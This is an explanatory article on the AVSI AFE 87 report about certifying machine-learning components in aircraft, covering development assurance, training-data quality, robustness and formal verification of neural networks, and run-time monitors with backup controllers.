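# The AFE 87 report on certifying machine learning in aircraft: findings and reception

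## The project and why existing certification rules do not fit learned components

AFE 87 was a research project on how to certify aircraft systems that use machine learning, run by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research cooperative at Texas A&M University. Before an aircraft enters service, its maker must satisfy a regulator that its systems are safe. The accepted methods assume that engineers write down what each part should do, then build it to match. With machine learning, a computer instead adjusts a program until its outputs fit a large set of examples. *Final Report AFE 87*, which AVSI published in June 2020, concluded that nobody could certify such a program for a safety-critical job with the tools and processes then in use.

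US companies set up AVSI in 1998 and later opened it to others, according to Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute increases its presence in Europe* (2013). Members split the cost of research into problems on which they do not compete, and AVSI offers them a "unified industry voice" in dealings with regulators. Ten organizations took part in AFE 87: the manufacturers and suppliers Airbus, Boeing, Collins Aerospace, Embraer, GE Aviation, Honeywell, Saab and Thales, plus two US agencies, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Matthew Carrico of Collins chaired the project, and seven of the named contributors came from the FAA. All eight companies stood to gain from an easy route to certification, so their agreement that none existed is more credible than the proposed remedies, which nobody in the project tried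 out.

The project had three parts: a literature search, a development process for systems that learn from data, and a study of ways to keep such systems within safe limits in flight. Four questions guided the project. What performance objectives must an applicant meet to show that the system works as intended in all foreseeable conditions? How can anyone tell that a training dataset is correct and complete? When does a change, such as a new sensor, require retraining, and how much? Can a simple, trusted monitor keep every kind of learned function within safe limits, or only some kinds?

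The members reviewed over 150 papers and ran no experiments. They found a huge literature on machine learning but very little on assuring its safety. Much of the report therefore rests on their own certification experience, mostly with airliners.

The final report is the project's main public product, and AVSI supplies the bibliography on request. Under AVSI's *Intellectual Property Rights* rules, a project's results stay closed for three years unless every participant agrees to release them. AVSI (2020) announced that the members had agreed to publish in order to stimulate research. No separate paper or talk from AFE 87 has been found, and AVSI's *Machine Learning* news archive holds only that announcement. Alwyn Goodloe, one of NASA's two contributors, has written and lectured on the same problem, but under NASA's name. AVSI planned a follow-on project to try the recommendations on a worked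 case between July 2020 and August 2021, but its *AFE 89* page still describes the project as in development.

The members concentrated on artificial neural networks because most of the literature did. A network consists of layers of simple units called nodes. Each node multiplies each output a₁, …, aₙ of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function f to the sum, which gives the output f(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ). One common f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in examples, a formula measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. AVSI's small example network, with three inputs, three inner layers of six nodes and two outputs, already has 102 weights. Networks that read camera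 images can have millions, and no engineer chooses any of them. A part of a system that gets its behavior this way is called a learned component.

### How the existing standards build confidence

US airworthiness rules for airplanes and helicopters require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". For a system that steers by camera, those conditions include rain, snow, dust, icing, odd viewing angles and a scratched lens. AVSI concedes that the list may be endless.

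As of 2020, industry met the test mainly through four documents. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4754A, on the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761, on safety assessment. RTCA, another standards body, publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. Together, the four documents describe development assurance, a set of planned steps for building confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements and design.

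The process begins with analysts working out what would happen if each aircraft function failed. They grade the effect from A (could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). This grade becomes the function's assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. Designers then choose an architecture, which may include a backup, and assign a level to each piece of software or hardware in it, called an "item".

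System engineers write and validate the requirements, divide them among the items and hand them to the software and hardware teams. Those teams work under DO-178C or DO-254 and assume that the requirements are right. Each team maintains traceability, which means documented links in both directions between every requirement and the design, code and tests that meet it.

Suppose a requirement calls for a warning to sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Engineers trace this requirement forward to a few lines of code, and to tests that try low and high altitudes with the gear up and down. They must also be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement. They check this backward direction with structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercise. If a branch never runs in these tests, a test or a requirement is missing,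 or the branch does something nobody asked for. DO-254 has a counterpart for circuits, called elemental analysis.

AVSI draws two claims from this, that the item performs its function correctly and that it does nothing else. The second claim needs its own evidence because requirements-based tests do not check for unintended functions, which are behaviors that no requirement specifies.

### Where learned components break the chain

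The first problem is that data replace written requirements in a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), whose joint committee has been drafting a standard for machine learning, similarly contrast source code that engineers can trace to requirements with engineering from data.

AVSI uses an example from the car industry to explain why developers cannot simply write the requirements. A developer can write "detect pedestrians", but cannot refine that sentence into statements precise enough to code from, because pedestrians may crouch, carry umbrellas or push bicycles. The developer instead collects labeled pictures, which take the place of detailed written requirements.

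Training data are a poor substitute for a specification. A reviewer can read a specification and judge how safe a system built to it would be, but can't tell from a set of images how a component will respond to a scene outside that set. Nobody can guarantee that the images represent what the aircraft will meet. Human review, which the standards rely on most at the higher assurance levels, is also less effective, because image changes too slight for a person to notice can change a network's answer. AVSI suggests criteria for data quality but says that a training set alone may not be enough evidence for a safety argument.

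This part of the diagnosis does not apply equally to every learned component. In a later talk, Goodloe separated tasks that engineers could do by conventional means, where machine learning is merely cheaper or better, from tasks that nobody knows how to program. A specification can exist for tasks of the first kind. For example, a network that imitates a validated table of collision-avoidance advice can be checked against that table, whereas a network that looks for pedestrians or for obstacles on a taxiway has only its data as a specification. AVSI mentions both kinds of system but mostly writes as if all of them were like the pedestrian detector, which overstates the difficulty for the easier cases.

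The next break affects both kinds. An engineer cannot trace a network's weights back to even a perfect specification. AVSI points out that printing every weight and connection would reveal nothing about what the network is supposed to do. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023), an independent paper, also concludes that engineers cannot map the parameters of a network's inner layers to requirements, so the two-way link fails and regulators need additional means of compliance (other accepted methods of showing that a system meets a rule).

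Structural coverage fails along with traceability. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and almost any input exercises nearly all of it. A tester can therefore report near-perfect coverage after a handful of tests and still know almost nothing about how the component behaves, because its behavior depends on the learned weights. AVSI compares this to judging an operating system by testing the software layer that hosts it.

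AVSI's comparison of pruning to removing dead code is less convincing. Developers often prune a trained network by deleting the weights that contribute least, and can sometimes remove over 90 percent of the network with little loss of performance. But engineers remove dead code because it serves no requirement, whereas pruning removes weights because they have little effect on the output, and the remaining weights are no easier to trace to requirements than before.

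So no conventional method can rule out unintended function. As an example of the danger, AVSI retells the story of a military classifier that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had actually learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. AVSI presents the story as fact, but its footnote leads to a page by Gwern Branwen titled "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend", so the story is poor evidence that this happened, though the mechanism is plausible.

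AVSI's practical response is to ask for more kinds of requirement. Developers would still write ordinary ones, and would add five kinds specific to learned components:

- Behavior: the conditions in which the component may operate, the actions open to it, the limits on those actions, and how it should cope with inputs that nobody foresaw.
- Training process: the type and quality of the data, the kind of model, the optimization method, and the rule for when to stop, so that the network does not fit its examples too closely.
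- Performance metrics: how developers will score the component, from training through to service, since results in simulation can differ from results in the air.
- Inputs: their format, how the sensors capture them, and how the data seen in training differ from the data in operation.
- Outputs: their range and format, and the acceptable rate of errors.

The list is sensible, but most of it concerns what surrounds the function rather than the function itself. A developer following it would state the camera's resolution and how many missed pedestrians are tolerable, but would not have to define a pedestrian. AVSI seems aware of this gap, since it asks future researchers to work out how to specify the "unspecifiable".

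### Why the problem spreads to the whole system

An acceptable error rate is also unusual in a software requirement. When safety analysts estimate how likely an aircraft system is to fail, they assign probabilities to hardware failures but assess software only qualitatively. They assume that development at the right assurance level has made a dangerous design error unlikely enough to leave out of the calculation. That assumption does not fit a learned component, which is expected to be wrong some of the time.

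Aircraft often run the same software on several independent computers, so that one can take over when another breaks. This redundancy protects against broken hardware but not against a flaw in the software, because identical copies given the same input make the same mistake. If a network misses an obstacle, three copies of it will all miss it and outvote anything that disagrees. AVSI concludes that designers may need to rethink replication for learned components.

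Developers could train several different networks and let them vote, but AVSI doubts that anyone could ensure enough independence between them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, shows why independence matters in conventional software. It considers three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more coincide is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution, or roughly one in a hundred million over an hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the chance over the same hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. The paper cites a study in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.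 Networks trained on the same data could also fail together because of that shared data.

The other architectural remedy, a conventional monitor that can switch the learned component out, avoids this difficulty and brings its own.

### Why testing cannot fill the gap

For the most critical functions, AVSI rejects the idea that enough testing can make up for being unable to inspect a component's reasoning. It relies on the same paper by Butler and Finelli, which calculates how long such testing would take. If n copies of a system are tested until r failures occur, the expected wait is μr/n, where μ is the mean time to failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, μ is about 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for a single failure on a single unit takes around 1.14 million years. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the wait is 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000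 years on one unit and 11,400 on ten. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten units. These figures also understate the testing needed, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and a network, unlike a flight computer, costs almost nothing to copy. At ten inputs per second, one failure in a billion hours means one in about 36 trillion inputs. Ten thousand machines, each handling a thousand simulated images per second, could process that many in six weeks. Running enough tests is therefore feasible, but somebody must still know the right answer for every image and show that the simulator depicts rare and dangerous scenes accurately and produces them as often as they occur in real flight. A simulator error that mattered once in a billion hours would be as hard to find as an equally rare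 error in the network.

The argument also does not apply to every function. Observing one failure at a rate of one in 100,000 hours would take a little over a year with ten units, which a manufacturer could manage. Testing can therefore provide substantial evidence for functions whose failure would be a nuisance, but not for level A functions.

Conventional software does not pass the test of 114,000 years either. Regulators accept it because traceability, coverage and review provide a different kind of evidence. AVSI may be too confident in maintaining that these techniques have proved very effective at limiting design errors. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway grant that aviation software has a good safety record but argue that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. So although AVSI says that learned components cannot yet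 offer an equivalent level of confidence, nobody has measured the level they would have to equal. The comparison still holds in one respect, because an assessor can look inside conventional software and check it but mostly cannot do so with a network.

### The Overarching Properties

AVSI's suggested way forward comes from other work at the FAA and NASA. In 2014 Mike DeWalt, then the FAA's chief adviser on aircraft software, proposed a less prescriptive approach to certification that would not depend on any one technology. An FAA workshop in December 2015 began the effort that produced the Overarching Properties, three properties meant to justify approving any product that has all of them. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) sets out the finished text.

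Intent means that the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what its stakeholders want and what the regulations and the safety assessment require. Correctness means that the product matches that record under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the record requires has no unacceptable impact. AVSI's version, which follows an earlier draft, uses "safety impact" instead of "impact", but the difference is slight because Holloway defines an unacceptable impact as one that compromises the safety assessment.

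For a learned component, innocuity is the most promising of the three properties because it is less strict than the existing standards. Those standards require evidence that nothing unintended is present, while innocuity allows something unintended as long as it does no harm. A designer can sometimes show that it is harmless from outside the network, by limiting how the network's output can affect the aircraft. Intent still requires a complete record of the wanted behavior, which raises the pedestrian problem again, and correctness is still hard to show because of the limits of testing. AVSI acknowledges that the difficulty of arguing for the three properties "does not decrease, though the method of justification may differ".

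The method differs a good deal from DO-178C, which fixes the objectives and lets the applicant negotiate how to meet them. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a 2025 defense of the properties, explain that an applicant who uses them must also propose the objectives and argue that they suffice. Much therefore depends on the quality of the argument, and AVSI notes that industry has no accepted way to decide how much confidence such an argument deserves. Holloway says that the sufficiency of the three properties is an assumption nobody has yet conclusively demonstrated, and that his document is not official guidance. He also thanks three FAA staff who contributed to AFE 87, so AVSI's interest in the properties is not entirely independent.

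A later trial supports the admission. Daw and Holloway describe an assessment of a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. The monitor was a level D component, one grade above no safety effect. The assessors established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of doubts about how well the data represented real use. Daw and Holloway count the exercise as a success for the properties because it exposed this gap.

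## Training data, generalization and the verification of neural networks

If training data replace a written specification, someone has to show that the data are good enough. AVSI asked how to tell whether a training set is correct and complete, and gave usable advice about correctness but almost none about completeness.

### What checks on the data can show

AVSI took its account of data quality from a general programming textbook, Aurélien Géron's *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn and TensorFlow* (2017). It names three factors:

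- Representativeness: the data contain every foreseen scenario, with enough examples of the rare ones.
- Labeling: every example carries the right answer, and nothing has corrupted the answers during collection or storage.
- Sufficiency: there are enough examples for statistical significance, a number that depends on the problem.

Developers then divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to determine the network's weights. They use the test set, which contains examples the network has not seen, to check whether the trained design still behaves as required. They use the verification set last, once the network is running as executable code on its intended hardware, to look for errors introduced in the transfer.

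Keeping the data sets separate exposes a network that has merely memorized its training examples, but not a flaw that all the sets share. In the tank legend, the classifier failed in the field after scoring well on its test set, because the weather in the test photographs indicated the correct answer, as it had in the training photographs.

AVSI proposes five minimum criteria as a possible basis for future standards. The data should represent the problem, and the training and verification data should represent the way the system will be used. Developers should check inputs against the expected format, look for discrepancies and missing values, and look for inputs that depend on one another.

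A script can do most of the checking for the criteria on format, missing values and dependencies. The two criteria on representativeness state a goal without a measure or threshold. A developer can count the pictures of snowy taxiways if snow is on the list of conditions, but counting won't reveal a condition that nobody listed. None of the five criteria measures completeness, which is why AVSI denies that a training set can replace a specification.

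A test set supports a statistical claim about generalization, meaning correct behavior on inputs that were not in the training data. If a network makes no errors on n inputs drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 images without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or one error every five or six minutes at ten images per second. The claim also depends on the test inputs being drawn at random, and so being representative, which nobody knows how to check. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nevertheless wants applicants to put numerical bounds on generalization.

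### Robustness and its limits

Robustness, the tolerance of the output to small changes in the input, is easier to define. Much of the research on it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. AVSI reproduces one in which a barely perceptible change to a picture of a butterfly changes the network's answer to "hook" or "claw". AVSI worries less about attackers than about sensor noise, worn sensors and unfamiliar conditions, which also alter the input. Using attacks to judge how well a network tolerates noise is cautious, because an attacker searches for a harmful change among many harmless ones. AVSI admits that such harmful changes are unlikely to arise by chance.

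For a network f with a continuous output, such as an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centerline, AVSI's condition is

|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

where x is the input, Δ is the change to it, ‖Δ‖ is the size of that change and K is a constant. If K = 2 and the input changes by at most 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2. An estimate of 5 meters would stay between 4.8 and 5.2. If the aircraft is really 8 meters from the centerline, the estimate is stable and wrong.

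A smaller K is not always better, because a network with K = 0 ignores its input. AVSI calls training a robust network of this type "relatively trivial", since developers have well-known ways to limit how steeply the output varies. Limiting the slope is easy, but it is harder to do so while keeping the network as responsive as its task requires. AVSI leaves that balance to people who know the application.

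A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, is robust at an example x if

f(x + Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

so that the answer stays the same throughout a neighborhood of size ε. For images, researchers usually take the size of a change to be the largest change in any one pixel value, which lets every pixel change by ε at once.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number and outputs "obstacle" above 0 and "clear" below it, and ε = 0.2. The neighborhood of an example at 0.3 runs from 0.1 to 0.5, entirely on the obstacle side, so the classifier is robust there. It is not robust at 0.1, because that neighborhood runs from −0.1 to 0.3 and crosses the boundary. Moving the boundary to −0.2 would fix this, but the classifier would then label every clear scene between −0.2 and 0 as an obstacle.

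No classifier that can give more than one answer is robust everywhere, because a small change to an input near the boundary between two answers can change the result. Developers can therefore show robustness only around chosen examples.

That falls well short of generalization. If an example has the wrong label, the network may give that wrong answer throughout its neighborhood. The neighborhoods also cover very little of the input space. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, so that each neighborhood is 0.2 wide in every dimension. With five inputs, 5⁵ = 3,125 neighborhoods would fill the space. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and would need 5³⁰⁷² neighborhoods, a number with 2,148 digits. Most of that space is meaningless noise, but nobody can define which part contains real scenes. A small shift in the camera's position can change many pixels by more than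 ε, which puts the new image outside the neighborhood even though a person would call it the same scene.

### The methods available in 2020

AVSI reviewed two training methods that can show that every input near an example gets the same answer, which testing only some nearby inputs cannot do. The methods provide a certificate for each example where they succeed.

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method works on networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the nodes that turn negative sums into zero. The kink at zero makes exact calculation hard, so the method replaces it with a triangle. For a node whose sum can range from −1 to 1, the true output at a sum of 0 is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. Because the triangle's sides are straight, linear programming can bound the network's output over the whole neighborhood of an example. If even the worst output within those bounds gives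 the right class, the example is certified. The triangles allow outputs that the real nodes can't produce, so an example may not be certified even though the network is robust there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the worst-case error.

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang's method allows almost any smooth function in the nodes but only one inner layer. It calculates an upper limit on how much the output can grow within the neighborhood and penalizes that growth during training. Neither method certifies every training example, and AVSI found no useful guidance on choosing ε in either paper.

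AVSI concluded that certified training existed only for simple architectures, and that the literature on deep networks offered only verification and testing. But it also described Wong and Kolter's work as covering multi-layer ReLU networks, which contradicts this conclusion. Christensen and colleagues describe ReLUs as the default choice, so AVSI's advice to choose a simplified architecture, "e.g. a ReLU network", would have ruled out little that developers wanted to use. The real obstacle in 2020 was scale, and AVSI is more convincing when it says that "scalability to real-world problems remains an issue".

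For deep networks, researchers had also proposed neuron coverage, a counterpart of structural coverage. Pei and colleagues defined it as the share of a network's nodes that a set of tests activates. Tian and colleagues extended the idea to more kinds of network and generated more realistic tests by adding bad weather or lens distortion to road images. They checked only that the steering angle hardly changed, so they did not need to know the correct angle. The method found errors in networks for autonomous driving, but it would miss a network that made the same steering error in all weathers.

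Li and colleagues argued that such coverage measures could mislead, and AVSI complained that each study used its own measure and that nobody had worked out how the measures relate. Coverage can mislead because nodes act in combination. Three hundred nodes, each either on or off, allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), yet a handful of tests might activate every node at least once. A tester can use neuron coverage to look for failures, but a high score is poor evidence that there are none.

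Formal verification offers much stronger evidence. A ReLU network is a linear formula for any one pattern of on and off nodes, so a solver can check all the inputs that produce that pattern at once. Reluplex, a program by Guy Katz and colleagues, avoids going through every pattern by splitting a node into its on and off cases only when it has to. They tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had five inputs, five outputs and 300 inner nodes. An engineer can use it to check, for instance, whether a network ever advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Given enough time, the program returns a proof for every input in the stated range or a counterexample.

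The main problem with verifying ReLU networks was the time required. The task is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time of every known method grows very rapidly with the size of the network. AVSI noted that even a network for reading handwritten digits might have 630,016 ReLU nodes. Of two newer programs, ReluVal was up to 200 times faster than Reluplex and Neurify was 20 times faster than ReluVal, but nobody had shown that either worked on real systems.

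### What verification tools can prove now

The gap has narrowed a great deal since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools performed on a common set of problems. Each problem pairs a network with a property, and a tool solves it by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are some of the results:

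| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Best result by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 39 proved, 23 refuted |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 proved, 1 refuted |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 6 refuted |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 17 proved, 1 refuted |
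| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 proved, 75 unsolved |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days to solve, and the computation for others never finished. In 2025 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. MathWorks has also included a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, in its commercial software MATLAB since the first release of 2026.

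The best tools now calculate bounds layer by layer, much as Wong and Kolter did, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. If a node's sum lies between −1 and 1, splitting at zero gives two cases. The node is exactly linear in each, so the slack in the triangle disappears. Graphics processors handle many cases at once.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) still puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons. The VGG16 result shows that this limit is too low as a general rule. Size is also a poor guide to whether a network can be verified, since the transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, yet every tool failed on at least 75 of the transformer problems. The people who set those problems had removed the ones that a simple method could verify, so the result understates what the tools can do.

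What the tools prove matters more than the size of the network. The VGG16 problems test whether the network's answer stays the same when one particular picture is changed, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 pixel values. Even a perfect score would show only robustness around known examples, not generalization. The taxiing network's problems are broader because they cover ranges of aircraft positions and headings. This network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for the surroundings, because the researchers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera image. The proofs therefore apply to generated images, and somebody would still have to show that these match those from a real camera.

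The tools also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues describe a test of 50 problems with known but well-hidden counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, whose developers had designed the test, found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of these false properties, and another tool, CORA, for 18. The organizers also found that rounding could make a counterexample work on one computer and fail on another. On this evidence, a regulator could hardly accept a tool's claim of proof without a further check. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. The rounding problem is a good reason to keep AVSI's final round of checks on the target hardware.

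Christensen and colleagues used a different method to get a guarantee. The designers of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, computed the right advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can replace the table and takes up much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

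The team worked with simplified open-source versions of the table, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They ran trained networks on every entry. Wherever a network disagreed with the original table, they copied the original's answer into a small correction table, which takes priority over the network in flight. The combination therefore matches the original at every point of its grid. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97 percent of entries. The network and corrections together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turning, and more than ten times less for climbing and descending.

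The guarantee covers only the grid points. An earlier study of the same technique proved agreement across continuous regions between them, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those in the experiment. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance that found no tool was both complete (certain to reach an answer eventually) and scalable.

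AVSI's question about completeness can be answered in this case because the table was the specification from the start. A network that detects obstacles on a taxiway has no such table, and faster verification tools do not provide one.

### Interpretability as evidence

A developer without a specification might try to judge a network by how it reaches its answers, and AVSI reviewed several methods for examining this. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, and could show that a tank classifier was relying on the sky. Nvidia used heat maps to check that a driving network responded to lane boundaries and other vehicles. Developers can also train a simpler, readable model to imitate the network.

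AVSI recommends these methods for design and debugging, but says that they might not "directly provide sufficient evidence for certification". They help a developer test a guess about the network, but do not establish rules or limits that hold for every input. A heat map explains the network's output for only one image, and even that explanation can be misleading. Jinkyu Kim and John Canny, whose work AVSI describes, had to filter out highlighted regions that did not contribute to a driving network's output. A model that imitates the network is easier to read, but it may differ from the network in the rare cases that matter for safety, so a proof about the imitation would not carry over to the network on the aircraft.

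## Frozen networks, run-time monitors and backup systems

Because no method available in 2020 could prove a large network correct, AVSI also looked at ways to limit what a learned component can do in service. Developers can stop the component from changing after certification and add conventional equipment that takes over when something goes wrong.

### Three ways to use machine learning

Machine learning raises the fewest safety concerns when engineers use it only as a design aid and the learning algorithm does not run on the aircraft. An algorithm might search for the best settings of a flight-control loop, which otherwise takes many rounds of simulation and flight tests. Engineers then fix those settings in ordinary software and verify it in the usual way, for instance by measuring how far the loop is from instability.

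Developers finish training a frozen network before certification, then lock its structure and weights and disable any means of changing them on board. AVSI expected most early safety-critical applications to work this way. Freezing ensures that the network in the aircraft is the one the developers tested. It does not make the network better at handling unfamiliar inputs, and conditions keep changing after the freeze, as lenses wear and airports repaint their markings.

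The third mode uses experience in service to improve the network. AVSI advises against letting a network learn in flight because operators would no longer know exactly what each aircraft was running, pilots could not train for consistent behavior, and the network might learn something harmful. NASA had already run into some of these problems. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes NASA test flights between 2006 and 2008 of a controller whose network kept adapting in the air. The project found that the controller behaved unpredictably in unexpected flight and fault conditions.

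Under AVSI's rule, engineers should collect and select data from service, retrain the network on the ground, verify and validate it again, and have it recertified before it returns to the aircraft as a new frozen version. Regulators in the United States and Europe have also chosen to start with frozen networks.

### How much retraining a change requires

AVSI set out to establish how much retraining a developer must do after changing a sensor, the network's structure or the function in its nodes, but did not answer the question. AVSI tells developers to find out how new data affect earlier performance, without giving a threshold or procedure.

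A new camera produces different images, so the old training and test sets may no longer represent the network's inputs. If the network's structure changes, the data remain usable but the old weights no longer fit. If only the function in the nodes changes, the old weights still fit, but the network produces different outputs.

With conventional software, engineers use traceability to work out which tests a change affects. They can't do this with a network, because the same weights help produce many different answers, and retraining for one condition can alter the results in another. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) report results that illustrate this risk for networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from simulated camera images. A network trained only on overcast scenes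 had a mean squared error of 1.2 on overcast test images. A second network, trained on those scenes plus morning, afternoon and night ones, had an error of 2.7 on the same images. On night images, however, the second network had an error of 15.7, against 21.6 for a network trained only on night scenes. These were separately trained networks, not one network before and after an update, so the comparison is only suggestive.

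Even a little retraining therefore requires repeating all the tests. This is practical for the collision-avoidance networks of Christensen and colleagues, which a program can check against the original table. Training on a single workstation took about 77 hours for the turning system and 269 hours for the climbing and descending system. The developers of a camera system, by contrast, would have to collect and label new images.

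European guidance also leaves much of the judgment to the applicant. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, says that EASA expects an impact analysis whenever the onboard computing platform or the development environment changes, to determine which assurance objectives the applicant must reassess.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance means monitoring a function in operation and switching to a trusted backup when a safety limit is threatened. The best-known design is the simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex, less trusted one. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha.

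Some military jets already use the same principle to protect human pilots. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. With a learned component in the pilot's place, the sequence would be:

1. Trusted sensors measure the quantities on which safety depends, such as position, altitude and speed. The learned component may also use less trusted sensors, such as a camera.
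2. A monitor compares the trusted measurements with limits that engineers set in advance.
3. While the aircraft stays within those limits, a switch passes the learned component's commands to the controls.
4. When the aircraft approaches or crosses a limit, the monitor tells the switch to disconnect the learned component and connect the backup.
5. The backup carries out a simpler maneuver, which may be less efficient but must be safe.

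This architecture is a practical route to innocuity because engineers can build the monitor, the switch and the backup under existing standards. Safety then depends mainly on parts they know how to verify.

A run-time monitor reduces the assurance work only to a limited extent, because the monitor needs an assurance level that matches the function it protects. A level A function needs a level A monitor. AVSI also wants evidence that the backup is sufficient in every anticipated situation. The most favorable case is when the backup is really the main system and the learned component only improves fuel efficiency or ride quality. The learned component may then have a lower assurance level, provided its failures are harmless or the monitor catches them.

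AVSI describes two kinds of monitor. A system-level monitor checks the state of the aircraft regardless of how the learned component works, so it may need no changes when developers retrain the network. A tightly coupled monitor compares the network's internal data with a reference model, a specification or earlier recordings. Retraining would change those data, so designers would probably have to revise the monitor as well.

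Tightly coupled monitors also involve a timing trade-off. A monitor that approves each step before the next begins can slow the system down, while one that runs in the background takes longer to detect an error.

### What a monitor can check

To build a monitor, engineers need a specification, which is a precise statement of the property that must hold. They also need a trace, the record of sensor readings or internal states that the monitor examines. If φ is the specification, τ is the trace and L(φ) is the set of all traces that satisfy φ, the monitor checks whether

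τ ∈ L(φ)

Suppose φ requires an altitude of at least 500 meters. A trace of 620, 560 and 510 meters satisfies φ, but adding a reading of 490 violates it. A monitor that receives only altitude readings could not enforce a limit on bank angle. It could also miss a brief dip below 500 meters between readings, though AVSI considers periodic sampling often good enough for physical systems.

A monitor can check only what has happened so far in the current flight, so it supplements testing and verification but does not replace them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point. Once a trace violates the specification, designers need to have decided what the system should do next, which AVSI calls the steering problem. A satellite can point its antenna in a set direction, reboot and wait for instructions, but an aircraft has to keep flying.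 AVSI suspects that researchers have avoided the problem because the answer depends so much on the application.

AVSI's main example is a network that classifies images for an autopilot. Its specification might be that it "correctly classifies images 93% of the time". No monitor can readily check this on a single run, because one right or wrong answer doesn't show how often the network is right. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 2,500 independent images. The monitor would also have to know the right answer for each image, which would make the network unnecessary.

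The alternative is to require the aircraft to stay a safe distance from any object, which a monitor can check from moment to moment. To check the distance to other aircraft, the monitor may need only its own aircraft's position and motion and the positions the others broadcast by radio. This does not verify what the network has learned, because the monitor would not intervene even if the network mislabeled every image, as long as the aircraft kept its distance.

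The distance rule is also hard to enforce, because cranes and birds don't broadcast their positions. To protect the aircraft from "any object", the monitor needs a second detector that works without the network, and AVSI asks whether designers would have one they could rely on. Safety depends on the network only if the conventional detector misses some obstacles, and in that case the monitor will also miss some of the dangers the network was meant to find.

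### Whether the backup can act in time

AVSI concluded that simplex monitoring could maintain adequate safety if the system can detect and intercept out-of-bounds behavior within an acceptable delay. The report gives no figures for that delay.

An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose an aircraft and an obstacle are closing at 200 meters per second. The monitor and switch need 1 second, and the escape maneuver takes 10 seconds. The monitor must then act when the obstacle is at least this far away:

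200 × (1 + 10) = 2,200 meters

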